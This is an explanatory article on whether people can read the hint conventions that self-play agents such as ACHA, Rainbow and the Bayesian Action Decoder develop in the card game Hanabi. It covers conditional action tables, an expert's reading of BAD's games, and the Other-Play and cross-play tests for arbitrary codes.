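# Can people read the signalling conventions that learned agents develop in Hanabi and similar card games?

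## What is a signalling convention in Hanabi, and why do self-play agents invent their own?

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, in which players see everyone else's cards but not their own. They share one score and may communicate about the cards only through a small supply of hints, so good players learn to convey more with a hint than it literally states.

Computer programs learn to do this too. Researchers often train agents (programs that choose moves) by having each one play a vast number of games with copies of itself, and many of these pairs score close to the maximum. They do so partly by assigning meanings to hints, plays and discards. These meanings are not in the rules, and no person taught them to the agents. Hanabi is well suited to studying whether people can read them, because its rules fix exactly how much a hint conveys on its own.

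### The rules for two players

The deck has 50 cards in five colours: red, yellow, green, white and blue. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Each player holds five cards facing their partner, and together the players try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5.

On each turn a player gives a hint, discards or plays. A hint uses one of eight shared hint tokens. The player names a colour or a rank, which must be one the partner holds, and points out every card in the partner's hand that has it. A discard removes a card from the game, face up, and recovers a token, so players may not discard while they have all eight. A played card joins its colour's stack if it is the next rank in that stack. Otherwise it goes to the discard pile and the pair loses one of three lives. Completing a stack also recovers a token. The player draws a replacement after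 any play or discard.

The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the players lose their third life, or when each player has had one more turn after someone draws the last card. Each card on the stacks is worth a point, for a maximum of 25. Under the published rules, players who lose their third life score zero. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) adopted that rule in *The Hanabi Challenge*, which proposed the game as a research problem. Much other work counts the cards on the stacks even when the players lose their third life. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, call the two methods strict and partial scoring. The choice has little effect on the scores of partners who trained together but a considerable effect on those of strangers, who misread each other and lose lives, so comparing scores across papers requires care.

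Hints are scarce. Bard and colleagues calculate that a two-player game allows at most 29: eight from the starting tokens, four from completed stacks, and up to 17 from discards. Fully identifying the 25 cards the players need would take 50 facts, a colour and a rank for each card. A hint that applies to several cards gives several facts at once, but not always the ones the partner needs next.

### One hint, read twice

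Suppose Ann and Ben are a few turns into a game. The red stack is at 1 and the other four are empty. Ben's cards, from oldest (slot 1) to newest (slot 5), are a blue 4, a red 2, a green 3, a yellow 4 and a white 2. He sees no red cards in Ann's hand, and the discard pile is empty. Ann tells Ben that his slot 2 card is red.

The literal content of her hint is that slot 2 is red and that slots 1, 3, 4 and 5 are not, so none of those four cards is a red 2. Ben can see one of the ten red cards, on the stack. The other nine are out of sight: two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and the 5. Only a 2 would fit, so the card in slot 2 is playable with probability 2/9. Its literal failure probability, the chance that it fails given only the hints and the cards in view, is 7/9, or about 78%. On this reading, he should not play slot 2.

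Now suppose Ben asks why Ann chose that hint. She had eight legal hints (five colours and three ranks), and she can see the card and knows that he cannot. Hinting at a red 4 now would waste a token, so the card is probably the red 2, and he plays it. Bard and colleagues describe the same inference in an example of their own, and add a subtler one. Because Ann named the colour rather than the rank, Ben might suspect that he has another 2. A hint of "2" would also have pointed to the white 2, which cannot be played yet. People do make this second inference, though it is weaker.

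A player can also compute the literal reading exactly in less clear-cut positions. Fukushima and colleagues go through every hand that the hints and visible cards allow, weight each by the number of ways the unseen cards could produce it, and add up the share in which playing the chosen card fails. This method ignores the partner's reasons for giving the hints. In their worked example, hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and to ranks 2 to 5, with the red stack at 1 and the blue at 3. The unseen copies leave eight equally weighted possibilities. Three are playable (one red 2 and two blue 4s), so the literal failure probability is 5/8.

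### Plays and discards can signal too

Players see every move, so any move can carry a meaning. *A Cooperative Benchmark*, in which DeepMind and Google Brain researchers announced their Hanabi software, gives an example. A player discards a card that she knows is a valuable red 2. The discard itself shows only that one red 2 is gone, but her partner can reasonably infer that the other is in their own hand. FireFlower, a hand-written program that Bard and colleagues tested, uses the same idea. To signal the second copy of a card to its partner, it discards a copy that both players know is playable. Its conventions locate the second copy closely enough that the partner may play it without ever receiving a hint.

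Human players also have signals of this kind. The H-Group, a community of online players, lists several in its *Summary / Cheat Sheet*. Late in the game, a player may discard from an unusual position to show a teammate that the card in the same position of the teammate's hand is playable. A player with several 1s to play can play them out of the agreed order to warn another player not to discard a particular card. Players can also learn from the absence of a hint. If Ann would always hint at a card in danger, her not hinting is evidence that no card is in danger.

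None of these signals is free. A hint uses a token and a discard uses up a card, and either one takes a turn.

### What makes a signal a convention

The usual definition of convention comes from the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). Lewis started from coordination problems, in which people want their actions to fit together and there is more than one good way to do it. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) calls his account arguably still the received view in philosophy and illustrates it with greetings. Some groups shake hands, some bow, some kiss on the cheek, and any of these works once a group has settled on it. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) apply the definition to Hanabi, where a convention is a self-sustaining pattern of play that solves a coordination problem with several possible solutions and gives an action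 a meaning beyond its direct effect.

"Self-sustaining" means that each player does best to keep to the regularity as long as the other does. If Ann points only at playable cards, Ben does best to play what she points at, and if Ben plays whatever she points at, Ann does best to point only at playable cards. "Among alternatives" means that another regularity would also have worked, such as using a hint to mark a card to keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that everybody eats and sleeps, but those regularities are not conventions.

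Lewis's definition was written for people, who have preferences and expectations. A trained agent has a policy, which is a rule that gives a move for every situation. Bard and colleagues warn that an agent's "conventions" are a convenient abstraction, since nothing in the agent stores them as such. The definition still applies to agents if the score replaces preferences. A regularity then sustains itself when neither partner could raise the average score by changing only its own part of it. An agent's or pair's code is the whole set of conventions it uses.

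### A code that people teach each other

The H-Group's system is an example of a large human code. The group began in February 2016. According to its *About* page, members agree on their conventions before a game, and they began to document them officially as the list grew. Newcomers learn the basics from *The Beginner's Guide*, an introductory course that takes about an hour, rather than by watching others play. The guide compares playing without the basics to people looking for one another in a dark room.

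One of its first lessons is the "chop", the oldest card in a hand that no hint has touched. A player who needs to discard discards the chop. Pan and Sierra's *Towards Convention-Based Game Strategies* gives two examples, renumbered here so that slot 1 is the oldest card. A player with no touched cards discards slot 1, and a player with touched cards in slots 1, 3 and 5 discards slot 2. The partner can then predict the next discard and needs to use a hint token only if that card is worth saving. The oldest card is a somewhat natural choice because it has gone longest without a hint, but a pair that agreed to discard the newest untouched card would be just as predictable.

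The chop also determines what a hint means. In the H-Group's system, a hint normally means either that a card is playable now or that the partner should save it for later, and players may give the second kind only to a card on the chop. Ann's "red" touched slot 2 while Ben's chop was slot 1, so an H-Group player would conclude that the card was playable and play it. If slot 1 had held a blue 5, a hint of "5" would have touched the chop and meant that Ben should keep the card.

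Other tables use different conventions. Board Game Arena, an online platform, lets the creator of a table display a convention and asks players who join to follow it.

### Why self-play rewards any code that works

In self-play, copies of one agent fill every seat. The agent starts with more or less random moves, and the training program adjusts it after each batch of games to make moves that led to higher scores more likely. Bard and colleagues trained one agent this way for 20 billion moves, which *A Cooperative Benchmark* equates to roughly 300 million games.

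The aim of the procedure fits in one line. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, write it as

π* = arg max J(π¹, π²)

where π¹ and π² are the policies of the two players and J is the score that they can expect together. Training looks for the pair with the highest J. A person who might later take one of the seats does not appear in the formula, so a code that a stranger could follow earns nothing extra.

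A signalling convention can start from a chance correlation. Suppose an untrained agent happens to name green slightly more often when its partner's slot 3 is playable. Playing slot 3 after "green" then succeeds slightly more often than other plays, so training strengthens that response, which makes "green" a better hint to give. After enough games, "green" means "play slot 3", regardless of which card is green. Training can also fail to produce a convention. Bard and colleagues point to a state in which players neither send signals nor respond to them. Neither player gains by changing first, because a signal helps only if one player sends it and the other responds.

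Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small game. Two players each choose one of ten levers, without talking, and earn a point if they choose the same one. Partners who train together settle on one lever and score every time, while strangers who choose at random match one time in ten on average. If one lever is instead worth only 0.9 points, strangers who reason about the game can both choose it because it is the only one that differs, and earn 0.9 every time. Self-play agents never choose it, because they train together and can get the full point by settling on another lever.

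Colours in Hanabi are much like those levers, because the rules treat all five alike. Each has the same ten cards and the same kind of stack. A code might give each colour its own message, such as red for "play slot 1" and blue for "play slot 5". Swapping red and blue in both the code and the deck pairs each game under the old code with a game under the new one that has the same moves, apart from the labels, and the same score. Since all shuffles are equally likely, the two codes have the same average score. The same holds for all 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 arrangements of the five colours.

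Self-play doesn't favour any of the 120 versions, so chance events in a training run can decide which one the agents learn. If two runs produced the same code apart from how it assigns colours, and each version were equally likely, their agents would agree completely in 1 case out of 120. On average, one of the five colours would mean the same to both agents, and in 44 of the 120 cases none would. Ranks can't be swapped this way, because 1s are more common than 5s and have to be played first. A convention that treats all colours alike, such as "the touched card is playable", has only one version, so swapping colours doesn't change it.

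Real codes can differ in more than their labels. Hu and colleagues found that one agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Cross-play means testing an agent with a partner it did not train with, often one from a separate run of the same method. In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, cross-play pairs averaged about 2.5 points, compared with about 24 in self-play. Fukushima and Puphal point out that such a drop proves that a convention existed but does not show what it was.

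### What it takes to read a code

"Readable" can mean that a person can guess a signal's meaning during play. Ann's red hint is readable in this sense. Bard and colleagues report that beginners signal playable cards in their first game, and confidently play cards they can only partly identify. A person couldn't guess "green means play slot 3" this way, because nothing about a green card points to slot 3.

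It can also mean that a person can learn the code when someone explains it. For example, HatBot, a hand-written program for five players, chooses an action to recommend to each of the other four players. It turns the recommendations into numbers, adds them with modular arithmetic (keeping only a remainder), and gives a hint that encodes the result. Each listener can see the other three listeners' hands, so they can work out those three recommendations and subtract them to find their own. Few people would guess this code, but Bard and colleagues judge that people could learn and follow it. A related strategy, which encodes the cards themselves, needs so much bookkeeping that they consider it impractical for people even with instructions.

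Reading a convention can also mean that an analyst works it out afterwards from records of play, by counting which moves follow which. The analyst has time and a computer, so may be able to identify clearly even a convention that no one could guess or use during play. But the analyst can only count signals that appear in the records. The H-Group's late-game positional discard, for example, can be explained in one sentence, but a modest number of recorded games might contain hardly any instances of it.

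## What codes have been found in learned agents, and how were they read?

Researchers have read the codes of trained Hanabi agents mainly by counting which moves follow which over many games, and by going through individual games to work out what each move signalled to the partner. Bard and colleagues used counts to compare agents from separate training runs. The developers of a stronger agent, the Bayesian Action Decoder, also reported a few counts and had an expert look through some of its games.

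### Counting which moves follow which

In a two-player game there are 20 possible moves: discarding one of five cards, playing one of five cards, naming one of five colours, or naming one of five ranks. A conditional action table has a row for each of these moves and a column for each move that the partner might make next. Every entry is a percentage:

P(b | a) = (number of times b came straight after a) ÷ (number of times a occurred)

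The base rate of a move is its share of all moves. If the partner's next move were unrelated to the move before it, every row would be close to the base rates. Discarding slot 4 makes up 10% of one agent's moves, but 45% of the moves right after a yellow hint. An entry like this shows that two moves go together, but it doesn't show why they do.

Bard and colleagues published five of these tables for two-player agents. Two are for agents from separate runs of the Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent (ACHA), in which one output of a neural network chooses moves and another estimates the points still to come. Training makes a move more likely if it turns out better than the estimate. The other three are for agents from separate runs of Rainbow, which learns to predict how many points each move will lead to and picks the move with the highest prediction.

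The table below gives the partner's most frequent next move after each hint, for the two ACHA agents (A and B) and one of the Rainbow agents. Slot 1 is the oldest card and slot 5 the newest.

| Hint | ACHA agent A | ACHA agent B | Rainbow agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | discard slot 4 (38%) | play slot 5 (97%) | discard slot 2 (31%) |
| Yellow | discard slot 4 (45%) | play slot 2 (94%) | discard slot 2 (31%) |
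| Green | discard slot 4 (37%) | play slot 4 (99%) | discard slot 2 (30%) |
| White | discard slot 4 (44%) | play slot 4 (98%) | discard slot 1 or slot 2 (18% each) |
| Blue | discard slot 4 (44%) | play slot 2 (95%) | discard slot 5 (37%) |
| 1 | play slot 5 (64%) | play slot 3 (73%) | play slot 5 (50%) |
| 2 | play slot 5 (42%) | play slot 1 (47%) | play slot 5 (52%) |
| 3 | play slot 4 (26%) | play slot 1 (43%) | play slot 5 (47%) |
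| 4 | play slot 4 (55%) | discard slot 2 (32%) | play slot 5 (37%) |
| 5 | play slot 4 (55%) | play slot 5 (97%) | play slot 1 (29%) |

### Two ACHA agents with different codes

Agent A's colour hints all have much the same effect. Its partner, a copy of itself, discards slot 4 after 37% to 45% of them, depending on the colour, compared with a base rate of 10%. Bard and colleagues take the hint to mean that the partner can probably discard that card. That reading doesn't explain why the partner plays slot 1 or slot 2 after another 27% to 33% of the hints. A colour hint may have a second meaning, or its meaning may depend on something the table doesn't record.

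In agent B's code, the partner plays slot 5 after a red hint, slot 2 after yellow or blue, and slot 4 after green or white, each in at least 94% of cases. Some rank hints are less definite. After a hint of 2, the partner plays slot 1 in 47% of cases and slot 5 in 44%, so the choice between them must depend on something else.

Agent B's most common hint is 5, which it gives in 8% of its moves, and the partner plays its newest card after 97% of these hints. The hint's literal content is very unlikely to explain these plays, because the newest card would have to be a playable 5 almost every time, and a 5 is playable only once its stack has reached 4. The hint must often identify one card as a 5 and lead the partner to play another.

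Using two colours for one message is probably useful because it makes the message available far more often. Players may only name a colour that their partner holds, and a five-card hand from a full deck lacks green 31% of the time but lacks both green and white only 7% of the time. Shared meanings also reduce the number of equivalent codes. Swapping yellow with blue or green with white in agent B's code doesn't affect the next move, so rearranging the colours gives 5! ÷ (2! × 2!) = 30 different versions instead of 120.

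Agent B seems to signal with discards too. It usually discards its newest card. In about 1% of its moves it discards slot 4, and the partner then plays slot 2 in 71% of cases. It discards slot 3 about as rarely, and the partner then plays slot 1 in 53% of cases. Both replies have a base rate of 6%. A discard touches none of the partner's cards, so the information most likely comes from the choice of card to discard. The H-Group's late-game positional discard is similar, but it points to the slot in the partner's hand that matches the discarded one. Agent A's table has a similar entry, in which the partner plays slot 4 in 42% of cases after agent A discards its newest card, compared with a base rate of 10%.

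If agent A named green to agent B, agent B would almost certainly play slot 4, the card that agent A's usual partner would most often discard. To see how much such differences between codes matter, Bard and colleagues paired their ten best ACHA agents with one another. Each agent averaged 20 points or more with a copy of itself, but scores fell sharply in the mixed pairs. Under strict scoring, some agents scored close to zero with every partner except their own copies.

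### Rainbow agents learn similar codes

The three Rainbow agents are much more alike. After a hint of 1, 2, 3 or 4, the partner plays its newest card in 37% to 54% of cases, compared with a base rate of 17% for all three. After a hint of 5, the figure is 23% to 30%. Bard and colleagues conclude that Rainbow's rank hints typically mean the newest card is playable. This is the most common use of those hints, but it accounts for only about half of cases.

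Bard and colleagues' tables also show a looser but stronger pattern. In total, the partner plays some card after 66% to 92% of rank hints and discards some card after 60% to 91% of colour hints. Plays make up about a third of all moves and discards just over a quarter, so both ranges are well above the base rates. This doesn't prove that a colour hint means "discard", because an agent with no playable card to point out might name a colour just to use up its turn, and a partner with nothing to play would then discard anyway.

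Bard and colleagues found no evidence that it matters which colour a Rainbow agent names, but some of the entries suggest that it does. In one agent's games, the partner discards its newest card after 60% of white hints but only 5% of red ones. However, these figures rest on fewer cases than those for the ACHA agents, because colour hints make up just 4% to 5% of Rainbow's moves, compared with 14% to 16% of theirs. The agent may also name white and red in different situations, so the colour itself might have no effect.

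Bard and colleagues suggest two reasons why Rainbow's runs turn out so alike. First, a Rainbow agent receives only the current position and the last move, which limits the strategies it can learn. Second, Rainbow starts training by making a great many random moves, and nearly all of its early games end with three lost lives and no points. Its predictions therefore fall towards zero in every run, and the runs may start learning from effectively the same place.

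The agreement doesn't come with higher scores. The best two-player Rainbow agent averaged 20.64 points and the best ACHA agent 22.73. But each ACHA agent trained on about 200 times as many moves, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the two methods.

### What the counts leave out

A conditional action table doesn't record the cards in players' hands. In agent B's games, a play of slot 4 follows 99% of green hints. Green could mean "play slot 4" wherever the green card is, or agent B could be naming green only when slot 4 holds a playable green card. The table entry would be the same either way, so an analyst would have to go back to the games and separate the hints that touched slot 4 from those that didn't.

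Two moves can also go together because both are common at the same stage of the game. In one Rainbow agent's table, a hint of 1 follows 49% of plays from slot 4, although its base rate is only 9%. This agent rarely plays slot 4, and does so most often just after its partner has given a hint of 1, so those plays probably come early in the game, when the players are still pointing out 1s to each other. Playing slot 4 could also be a request for information about 1s, but that explanation is less simple.

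The table covers only pairs of consecutive moves. If a hint means "play slot 5, then slot 4", the partner makes the second play after the hinter has moved again, and the table counts it as a response to that later move. This is less of a problem for Rainbow, because it has no memory and can respond to an old hint only through what the current position shows. ACHA's network carries information from one turn to the next, so the meaning of a hint can depend on several earlier moves.

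Finally, the receiver may have acted only on a hint's literal content. In agent A's games, the partner plays a card after almost every hint of 1. At the start of a game every 1 is playable, so a partner who knew no conventions would do the same. An analyst can distinguish a convention from a literal reading only by working out what the partner already knew about the card, and the table's 400 percentages don't include that.

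### Signalling and listening

In 2019 Lowe and colleagues introduced the terms "positive signalling", which means that a message depends on what the sender sees, and "positive listening", which means that the message changes what the receiver does.

Either can occur alone. Suppose Ann names red whenever Ben's newest card is playable, but Ben ignores colours. Ann's hints depend on what she sees, and anyone who studied her games could learn to use the hints to predict whether Ben's newest card is playable, but the pair gains nothing. Now suppose Ben always plays his newest card after "red", while Ann picks colours at random. Ben responds to her hints, but most of his plays fail.

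A conditional action table mainly provides evidence about listening. Agent B's partner plays slot 5 after 97% of red hints and slot 2 after 94% of yellow ones, which is hard to explain unless it responds to the hint. A researcher can test this directly with a trained agent by putting it in the same position twice, changing only the hint, and seeing whether its move changes. But the two hints would differ in literal content, so a changed move wouldn't prove that a convention was responsible.

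Signalling is harder to see in the table, because the table doesn't record what the sender saw. An analyst would need to compare how often agent B names red when its partner's newest card is playable with how often it does so when the card isn't. The scores provide some indirect evidence. At the start of a game, a random card is playable with probability 15/50, or 30%. If agent B's red hints had nothing to do with its partner's newest card, most of the plays that follow them would fail, and the pair couldn't score well.

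### The Bayesian Action Decoder

ACHA and Rainbow learn to make the inferences they need from a partner's moves, but their networks don't show those inferences in a form people can read. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2019) introduced BAD, an agent that calculates the inferences explicitly. BAD keeps a shared belief, a set of probabilities for every card in both hands, based only on information that both players have.

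Before each turn, the program uses the shared belief to draw up a plan that gives a move for every hand the acting player might see. Both players know the plan. The acting player looks at the partner's actual hand and makes the move that the plan prescribes. Both players then rule out every hand for which the plan would have prescribed a different move. In the form of Bayes' rule:

new P(hand) ∝ old P(hand) if the plan gives this move for that hand, and 0 otherwise

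Suppose that Ben's newest card is playable with probability 30%, and leave aside the rule that he must hold a red card for Ann to name red. Under the plan, Ann names red whenever his newest card is playable, and also for some other hands with a combined probability of 10%. The chance that she will name red is therefore 40%. Once she does, Ben can rule out the hands for which she would have done something else, and the probability that his newest card is playable rises to 30/40, or 75%.

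Two players can hold about 62 trillion combinations of hands at the start of a game, too many to check one by one. BAD therefore keeps separate probabilities for each card and estimates each update from a random sample of possible hands. The researchers used 3,000 samples during training and 20,000 in the final tests.

BAD averaged 24.174 points over 100,000 games and got the full 25 in 58.6% of them, the best published result for two players at the time. That average uses partial scoring, and it falls to 23.917 under strict scoring.

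### What BAD's moves mean

Foerster and colleagues found some of BAD's conventions just by reading through its games. The clearest is that a hint of "red" or "yellow" means the partner's newest card is playable. The partner played that card on its next move after over 80% of these hints. Foerster and colleagues give no base rate, but this can hardly be chance, because plays from all five slots together make up only about a third of moves in the five agents that Bard and colleagues tabulated.

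The convention is useful because players usually know least about their newest card. A single hint can get that card played even without touching it. All the highest-performing agents that Foerster and colleagues studied used two colours for this message. This may be because a second colour makes the message available more often, although the researchers don't give a reason.

They also report that the partner discards its newest card after over 25% of "white" and "blue" hints. This is much weaker evidence of a convention, because BAD discards its newest card by default. Some of these discards probably happen because the hint gave the partner nothing better to do. Discarding the newest card makes up 14% to 19% of all moves in the tables for the Rainbow agents and agent B. Without BAD's own base rate, it's unclear whether white and blue hints make the discard more likely.

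BAD also sometimes conveys information to its partner by playing a card that can't go on any stack. Such a play loses a life as well as the card, so the information has to be very valuable. Foerster and colleagues don't explain what these plays mean, or how they distinguished them from mistakes.

### How much BAD conveys by convention

The shared belief let Foerster and colleagues measure how much the conventions contribute as a whole. During BAD's games, they compared this belief with versions that used only hints and card counts. They scored each version by its cross-entropy with the true hand. For a single card this is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the belief gives to the card's true identity. A probability of 1/8 scores 3 bits and a probability of 1/2 scores 1 bit, so lower scores are better.

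Including the inferences from players' moves reduced the cross-entropy by about 40%. Foerster and colleagues describe this as 40% less uncertainty, which matches the measurement, but also as 40% of the information coming from conventions, which is a different quantity. For example, a card drawn from a full deck starts with about 4.6 bits of uncertainty. Suppose hints and card counts reduced that to 2 bits, and conventions then reduced it by 40%, to 1.2 bits. The players would have gained 3.4 bits in total, with only 0.8 of them, or 24%, coming from conventions.

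The measurement also requires BAD's plans, because without them an outsider couldn't tell which hands each move rules out. An analyst can calculate another measure, Fukushima and colleagues' convention gap, from game records alone. It is the mean literal failure probability of the cards played minus the share that actually failed, in percentage points. A large gap means that plays succeeded much more often than the literal content of the hints would suggest.

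### What an expert could read

David Wu, who wrote FireFlower, looked over some of BAD's games, and Foerster and colleagues printed his emailed comments in an appendix. He had relevant experience because he had built FireFlower around human-style conventions and had to write each one as a rule. In FireFlower, for example, a hint at a useless card means the partner should protect the cards older than it. Wu could also inspect BAD's shared belief, so he didn't have to judge a hint's effect only by what the partner did next.

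He agreed that red and yellow mark the newest card as playable. He noticed that BAD also often does this the way people do, by hinting the newest card's own colour or rank. When there is a choice, BAD picks the hint that also conveys something else useful, such as another card that the partner can play later.

A hint that touches several cards often means that the partner should play more than one of them. The order of play was usually newest first after "red" or "yellow" and oldest first after a direct hint. The shared belief showed a definite order in every case Wu checked, but he hadn't seen enough cases to work out the rule behind it.

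Some hints take effect later. BAD may hint at an older card that is one step away from being playable, such as a blue 3 when the blue stack is at 1. The shared belief may not identify the right card at first, but it gradually does as other moves rule out alternatives. The partner can then play the card once the blue 2 is down, without another hint. In a conditional action table, this would look like a hint with no particular effect, followed much later by an unexplained play.

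Wu could also describe how BAD protects cards. FireFlower and the H-Group discard old cards, but BAD discards its newest, so a valuable card is at risk as soon as a player draws it. A green hint that doesn't touch the newest card seems to mean the partner should keep that card. Wu suspected that it specifically means the card is a 5, because every example he remembered involved one.

BAD gives these warnings so reliably that if a player does almost anything else, the partner can infer that its own newest card is neither a 5 nor the last copy of a card. The lack of a warning means little when the partner holds another card that both players know is safe to discard, because the newest card is then in no immediate danger. A table of the most frequent replies would hardly reveal this convention, because a warning rules out one move and the partner can still make any other.

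Wu couldn't work out some other parts of the code. BAD uses some hints to tell its partner to discard a card other than the newest, which stops unplayable cards from building up in the hand, but he hadn't worked out which hint means which card. Naming red or yellow already means "play the newest card", so BAD needs another way to point out older red and yellow cards. Wu thought it had one but didn't identify it. He also saw BAD hint at every card except one over several turns, and wondered whether this sometimes meant the remaining card was playable. He said he would need more examples to be sure.

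### How he told sensible conventions from odd ones

Wu didn't define what makes a convention odd, but his examples show that he expected a sensible signal to have a consistent meaning and to give the partner information it can use soon. The strangest signal he found was in a game where some discards implied that a particular card in the other player's hand was almost certainly red. The information had little immediate use, because the card wasn't playable yet and the player wasn't likely to discard it soon. Wu supposed that BAD's conventions would have required some other move if the card hadn't been red.

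He considered this kind of extra information the least human part of the code. It was less common than he expected, especially with plays and discards. He thought this was because players need to play and discard constantly, whatever their partner holds. If each of those moves also had to convey something about the partner's hand, players would often be unable to make the move they needed.

Most of BAD's hints seemed to him sensible and explainable, and only a few seemed "weird". But he saw no reason in principle why an agent couldn't learn a code that people would find extremely hard to follow, such as one whose meanings all changed with the turn number, repeating every three turns. He thought BAD's early-game conventions were far more efficient than those people develop naturally, though not necessarily better than the artificial codes people have designed.

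His verdict is partly a prediction, because he counted as explainable some hints that he couldn't yet explain but expected to understand after seeing more games. The comments don't include a test of that prediction, such as using his readings to predict moves in games he hadn't seen. Foerster and colleagues call the analysis anecdotal, and it covers a small number of games by one agent.

Wu also found moves that were probably mistakes. In one game, the players were close to winning and both knew which of their cards were playable, but one gave a hint instead of playing. The shared belief showed that the hint conveyed nothing useful and made the partner less likely to identify one of its cards correctly. The partner then discarded a useful 4 for no good reason.

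Wu suggested that training corrects such errors only weakly because they lower the average score so little. Losing the first copy of a 4 usually matters only if the second copy is the last card in the deck. Someone who had only the record of moves could easily have mistaken that hint for part of the code.

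## What separates an understandable convention from an arbitrary one?

David Wu relied on his own judgement to tell BAD's sensible conventions from its odd ones. Researchers also use four tests that others can repeat. Three of them pair an agent with a new partner, either a relabelled copy of itself, an agent from another training run or a model of human players. The fourth measures how much a player knew about the cards it played. Each test misses something, and a convention that passes one can fail another.

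### From literal content to label codes

In the earlier example, Ann tells Ben that his slot 2 card is red while the red stack is at 1. Her hint could have any of the following meanings, which depend more and more on prior agreement:

- Slot 2 is red and the other four cards aren't. This is the literal content. The rules guarantee it, so Ben doesn't need to know anything about Ann.
- Slot 2 is playable. Ben can infer this from their shared aim, because Ann would have little reason to spend a token on the card otherwise. He has to assume that she plays sensibly, but not that they have agreed on anything.
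- Ben should keep slot 2 for later. He would conclude this if the pair used rank hints for cards to play and colour hints for cards to keep. This rule is short and treats all five colours alike, but the opposite rule would also have worked.
- Ben should play slot 2 because red always means "play slot 2", even when the red card is in slot 4. This is a pure label code. Nothing connects red with slot 2, so a stranger would need an explanation or a long record of games.

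*Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018), a blog post by a programmer of Hanabi bots, grades human conventions in a similar way. It calls discarding the oldest unknown card almost self-evident, and taking a hint at a specific card to mean "play it now" less obvious but still highly intuitive. The post compares this to two friends who have agreed to meet at San Francisco's City Hall without saying exactly where, and who would probably both go to the main entrance.

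Whether a convention seems self-evident depends on a background that people share but trained agents may lack. BAD, for example, discards its newest card by default. Hu and colleagues exclude this background from the problem they study, so their agents can coordinate only through the structure of the game.

That structure sometimes singles out one answer. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which two players each choose one of three levers, see each other's choice and then choose again, aiming to match both times. If their first choices differ, both can move to the lever that neither chose. If their first choices match, both can stay, because moving would leave two levers to choose between. With only two levers, staying and switching after a match work equally well. People would probably still stay, but an agent that learns from random moves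 has no reason to prefer staying.

One signal can combine an inference from shared aims with an arbitrary choice. Bard and colleagues' example is the "finesse", a common tactic among experienced players. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara play in that order, the white stack is at 1, the red stack is empty, and both green 2s are in the discard pile. Ann tells Cara that one of her cards is a 2. It is the red 2, but Cara will probably take it for the white 2 and play it. Ben expects this mistake and wonders why Ann would cause it. The best explanation is that Ben holds the red 1 and can play it first, which makes Cara's card playable. Ben can infer all this from the players' aims, but to identify which of his cards is the red 1, the players also need an expectation about its position, such as that it is his newest card.

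### Swapping the colours

A label code fails when partners disagree about the labels. To test for one, a researcher makes a copy of an agent with some of the colours exchanged, both in what the copy sees and in the hints it gives, and pairs the copy with the original. In Muglich and colleagues' notation, the agent fails the test if

J(π) > XP(π, φ(π))

where π is the agent's policy, φ(π) is the relabelled copy, J is the self-play score, and XP is the average score of the mixed pair over both seating orders.

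The partner of ACHA agent B plays slot 5 after the hint "red" and slot 2 after "yellow". In a copy with those two colours exchanged, "red" means "play slot 2", but the original would respond to it by playing slot 5. Exchanging green and white would do much less harm, because both mean "play slot 4". A single exchange can therefore miss a label code, so a thorough test averages over many of the 120 arrangements of the colours.

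Other-Play builds this test into training. For every game, the program draws a separate random arrangement of the colours for each player, so the card that one player sees as red may look blue to the other. The hint still points out the same cards, but the name of the colour can't carry an agreed message. The training aim becomes

π* = arg max E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

where E_φ is the average over all the arrangements. The aim of self-play is the same except that it lacks this averaging.

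In the lever game, Other-Play selects the 0.9-point lever, because a player who chooses a 1-point lever has only a one-in-nine chance of matching a partner whose levers have been relabelled. Hu and colleagues also prove that if two designers can't rely on labels and one uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too.

In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a strong self-play method. They trained 12 agents with each version, using four network designs. With Other-Play, the average cross-play score rose from 2.52 points to 15.32, while the self-play score stayed at about 24. Training agents to predict whether their own cards were playable or safe to discard also helped. These agents averaged 17.65 in cross-play without Other-Play and 22.07 with it. Hu and colleagues think the prediction task encourages agents to act on literal content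 and confident predictions.

Relabelling colours can't detect an arbitrary rule that treats all colours alike. For example, the worst partner for one of the Other-Play agents used every colour hint to mean "play slot 5", which a stranger would be unlikely to guess. Other-Play doesn't relabel ranks, because they aren't interchangeable, so a code in which "1" means "play slot 3" and "2" means "play slot 5" would pass the test. The designer also has to tell the program which features are interchangeable.

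### Training again from scratch

If a convention arose by chance, a second training run will probably produce a different one. Cross-play between runs can therefore expose arbitrary conventions of any kind, including those that don't depend on colour names. Researchers usually measure the gap between the average self-play and cross-play scores.

A small gap shows that the runs produced compatible codes, but not why. The game may favour one convention, or the training method may have a bias that every run shares. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) reports that agents trained with Other-Play in Hanabi consistently use rank hints to tell a partner to play a card. The researchers also trained an agent to use colour hints in roughly the same way, just by giving it an extra reward for colour hints early in training. The rank convention therefore had a workable alternative, but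 repeating the original training wouldn't have revealed it.

Most cross-play experiments also use the same program for every run and change only the random seed, the number that determines the chance events in training. Teams working independently would write different programs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences matter for Other-Play in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*. They made 22 versions of one program by varying details such as the type of memory network, the number of layers, the starting weights and the learning-rate schedule, and trained eight agents with each. They discarded 11 versions whose agents averaged less than 5 points in self-play.

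With the remaining 11, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points in cross-play (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17), and agents from different versions averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94). Changing only the seed therefore appears to reveal about as much incompatibility as changing both the seed and the program. But one team produced all the versions, using a list of known variations and one learning algorithm, IPPO. The game was Yokai, another cooperative card game, and Wolski and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for other games and methods.

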